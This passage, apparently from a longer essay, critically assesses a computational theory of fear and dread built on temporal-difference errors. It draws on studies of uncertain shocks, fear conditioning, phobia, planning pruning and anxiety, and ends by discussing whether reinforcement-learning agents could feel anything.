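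Dread may not be the same as fear. Berns and colleagues thought dread came partly from attention to the expected physical sensation, not simply from fear or anxiety. *Social discounting of pain* notes that researchers use "dread" to mean a feeling, the choice of earlier pain, or both. Choosing an earlier shock does not prove that the wait is frightening. Belief-desire theory also limits fear to uncertain outcomes.

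Uncertainty seems to make waiting worse. In *Dread of uncertain pain*, Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017) showed people one cue that was always followed by a shock, one that was followed by a shock half the time, and one that never was. People reported more anxiety after the uncertain cue than after the one that guaranteed a shock. In 2016, Archy de Berker and colleagues had people guess whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, and gave them a shock whenever there was one. Their stress was greatest when the odds were even, which is also when p(1 − p), and therefore simulated fear, is greatest.

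These results are good evidence for the shape of the formula between even odds and certainty, but they show only that anxiety is lower when the shock is certain, while the formula puts fear at zero. If a certain shock causes some emotion other than fear, the theory still has to account for it. Distress is the obvious candidate, but it is also zero once the agent fully expects the harm.

Broekens has since co-written a model that avoids part of this problem. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* observes that earlier models often label numerical error signals as emotional states without a psychological basis. In its dice game, an agent's goal is to throw a six. Its affect starts at −5, rises to −4.83 when it gets the chance to throw, and then becomes +1 for a six or −5 for anything else. A miss has its full effect even though the agent had assigned it a five-in-six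 probability. But this version of the model responds only to events that have happened, so it cannot yet represent dread.

### Fear without simulation

An animal can learn to fear something without simulating anything. In fear conditioning, a harmless cue, such as a tone, is repeatedly followed by a shock until the cue alone causes a fear response. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, describe the standard explanation, the Rescorla-Wagner model, which stores a value for the cue and corrects it after each trial. They also report that skin conductance, a measure of sweating, changes with this value.

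With a shock worth −1 and a learning rate of 0.3, the stored value and simulated fear move in opposite directions. The table assumes that the animal already knows the shock will follow and that its stored value is still catching up:

| Cue and shock pairings so far | Stored value of the cue | Simulated fear during the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| 3 | −0.66 | −0.34 |
| 10 | −0.97 | −0.03 |

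As the animal learns, its bodily response should grow, but simulated fear nearly disappears.

A defender of Broekens's theory can reasonably reply that the tone is itself unexpected, so its arrival produces a TD error. If the animal expected nothing before the tone, this error is roughly equal to the tone's stored value, which is −0.97 after ten pairings. Broekens would call this reaction distress at bad news rather than fear, and it requires no simulation. This would explain a burst of sweating when the tone starts, but not fear that lasts throughout the tone.

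Conditioned fear can also return after extinction, even though nothing bad has happened since. Neither the Rescorla-Wagner model nor an agent that counts outcomes would predict this, because their estimates change only with new experience. The usual explanation is that extinction creates a separate memory of safety, which competes with the original one. Yamamori and Robinson cite a study in which people who tended to form new safety memories were more likely to become afraid again than those who revised the original memory. But in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, re-experiencing symptoms were associated with a weaker tendency to form safety memories, so the relationship cannot be that simple. To reproduce this return of fear, a simulated-fear agent would need a world model with two hidden situations, one dangerous and one safe, and would have to be uncertain which one it was in.

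In *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016) propose a model that combines reflexes and simulation. They describe rats that explore cautiously where a predator has been, freeze when a warning signal comes on, and jump, bite and vocalize just before and after a shock. In the model, a Pavlovian system stores the value of each cue and triggers a fixed reaction, such as freezing, while a goal-directed system simulates the results of possible actions. The Pavlovian system has more influence when a threat is close or hard to control, and the goal-directed system has more when it is distant or controllable.

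They measure control as the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. Their simulated rat can press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing. After a red light, the lever always prevents a shock worth −1, so the best action is worth 0, the worst −1, and the gap is 1. After a black light, the best action prevents the shock only 20% of the time, so its value is −0.8 and the gap is 0.2. The rat learns to press the lever after the red light. After the black light, it gets shocked so often that it starts to freeze. Freezing guarantees a shock, which lowers the cue's value further and makes freezing more likely.

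On this view, Broekens's theory describes the part of defensive behaviour that relies on planning. This division is less arbitrary than calling startle a non-emotion, but it suggests that "fear" is the wrong name for the signal, which may be closer to anxiety. Psychologists commonly use "fear" for responses to a close, immediate threat and "anxiety" for responses to a distant or uncertain one, although Yamamori and Robinson warn that this may oversimplify what happens in the brain. Simulated fear also tends to grow as the danger approaches, when simulation has the least influence in Rigoli and colleagues' model.

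### Fearing what one knows to be harmless

Someone with a phobia may be sure that a house spider is harmless and still be terrified of it. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. They are a problem for any theory that derives fear from belief, because an agent that assigns zero probability to harm should then feel no fear.

In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (2022), Sharp, Russek and colleagues found a mild version of this in a game with 192 online participants. Each of two keys could reveal a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with probabilities that drifted over time. On some trials only gold circles counted, earning a point, and on others only black circles counted, losing a point. The rule stayed on the screen while people decided, so they didn't have to remember it.

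Participants often kept avoiding the black circle when it was worth nothing. They were better at ignoring the gold circle when it did not count. Some of this may have been a sensible way to save effort, since the goal changed on 41.8% of trials. But in simulations, an agent that followed the current rule earned around 40% more than one that always chased gold and avoided black.

The result suggests how simulated fear could survive a change of belief. The participants' choices reflected up-to-date knowledge of which key led to which circle, but an outdated sense of how bad the black circle was. An agent could make the same mistake if its world model was correct but its stored value for the feared state was wrong. Its rollouts would accurately predict meeting the spider, and the old value would make that prospect frightening. This defence is plausible, but it means that a person's stated beliefs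 do not fully determine their fear. Sharp and colleagues also did not measure fear, and losing a point is very different from having a phobia.

### Stopping at a loss, and failing to stop

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that people planning several moves ahead in a task stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. They did this even when stopping led to much worse results, and dislike of losses alone could not explain it. The researchers call this pruning because it cuts branches off the tree of possible futures.

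Pruning can change the signal from hope to fear. Suppose the current stored value is 0, and a sequence first loses 70 points and then gains 140. Its TD error is +70 if someone simulates both steps, but −70 if they stop at the loss and assume that nothing follows. Pruning can also hide a larger loss after the first one. The resulting fear would depend on where the person stopped simulating as well as on what could happen. The 2016 agent's search has a milder form of this bias because it spends less time on actions that turn out badly.

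Defenders of the theory can argue that pruning supports it, since an imagined loss immediately affects thinking. Fear might then help control simulation as well as result from it. But the published formula describes fear only as a result of simulation.

Huys and colleagues also found more pruning in people with more symptoms of low mood. This contrasts with an older hypothesis, which links pruning to the brain chemical serotonin and predicts that people with less serotonin will prune less, and so would consider more bad futures. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* examined pruning in depression but took no neurochemical measurements, so it could not test the link to serotonin.

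Worry looks like the opposite of pruning, since a worried person keeps returning to a bad future. If worry is risk-averse planning, anxious people should simulate threats more. In an exploratory analysis, Sharp and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people who worry a lot have more trouble giving up the goal of avoiding punishment. They did not find this in people with obsessive-compulsive symptoms or physical symptoms of anxiety.

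Anxiety does not seem to impair planning in general. In *Experimentally induced and real-world anxiety have no demonstrable effect on goal-directed behaviour*, Gillan, Vaghi and colleagues (2021) made healthy volunteers anxious by having them breathe air with 7.5% carbon dioxide. In one experiment, 43 people breathed this air and 45 breathed normal air while they learned whether pressing a key affected their rewards. In another, 50 people did the two-step planning task under both conditions. The gas raised heart rate and anxiety considerably but had no detectable effect on performance.

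The third experiment used data from 1,413 people online. Those who had recently had panic attacks or stressful life events planned slightly less, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that anxiety replaces planning with reflexes. The rule from Rigoli and colleagues could still hold, because it concerns how close and controllable a threat is, and the gas made people anxious without any threat in the task.

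Anxious avoidance may be explainable without simulation. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* studied 372 people, then repeated the experiment with another 627. Participants who became more anxious during the task avoided options linked to punishment, even when this reduced their total reward. Greater sensitivity to punishment relative to reward best explained this behavior. A model-free agent with larger penalties would behave the same way.

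### Would such an agent feel anything?

Broekens says that machines with these signals simulate emotions but do not feel them, just as a weather simulation does not produce rain. He adds that machines cannot experience anything "at least at this point", which leaves open whether future machines could.

His test for animals is easier to pass. He considers a species a candidate for emotion if it learns from the delayed effects of its actions in a way that only TD errors can explain. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents also learn from delayed effects through TD errors, but he limits the test to naturally evolved species. His reason seems to be that animal emotions build on a body with hormones, needs and a drive to survive.

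Functionalists would challenge that limit. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, so they think a machine with the right organization could have one. The dispute is about whether simulated fear would be real fear, the way a simulated calculator really adds, or only a model of it, the way simulated rain isn't wet. Experiments on TD errors cannot settle this.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took functionalism as a working assumption and listed indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. One indicator is learning from feedback to pursue goals, which the 2016 agent would meet. Others include a workspace that makes information available throughout the system and the ability to monitor one's own perceptions, and the agent has neither. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate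 for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

Functionalism implies that the 2016 agent's F is not fear, despite its name, because it has no effect on what the agent learns, attends to or does. The TD errors that Dreamer computes in imagination aren't called fear, but they are better candidates because they change the agent's policy.

The disagreement matters more for agents that simulate many bad futures. For the delivery robot in the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 rollouts ended in a jam or a fall. If it ran 1,000 rollouts before each decision and made ten decisions a second, it would simulate more than two million accidents an hour. If Broekens is right about machines, none of this matters to the robot, and the remaining concern is that people might pity it or trust it too much because it looks afraid.

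If functionalists are right, and a future agent had whatever else feeling requires, it would be unclear how to count these simulated accidents. Broekens argues that rumination causes people real distress because repeated imagined errors affect them as though the events were happening. By that reasoning, every bad rollout might count. F would not reflect their number, because it barely changes once the search has found the worst outcome, so deliberately oversampling disasters could add bad futures without changing F. A cautious designer could reduce the number by running rollouts only when a stored danger estimate was high.

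F would be a poor measure of such an agent's welfare anyway, because it leaves out any harm the agent fully expects.
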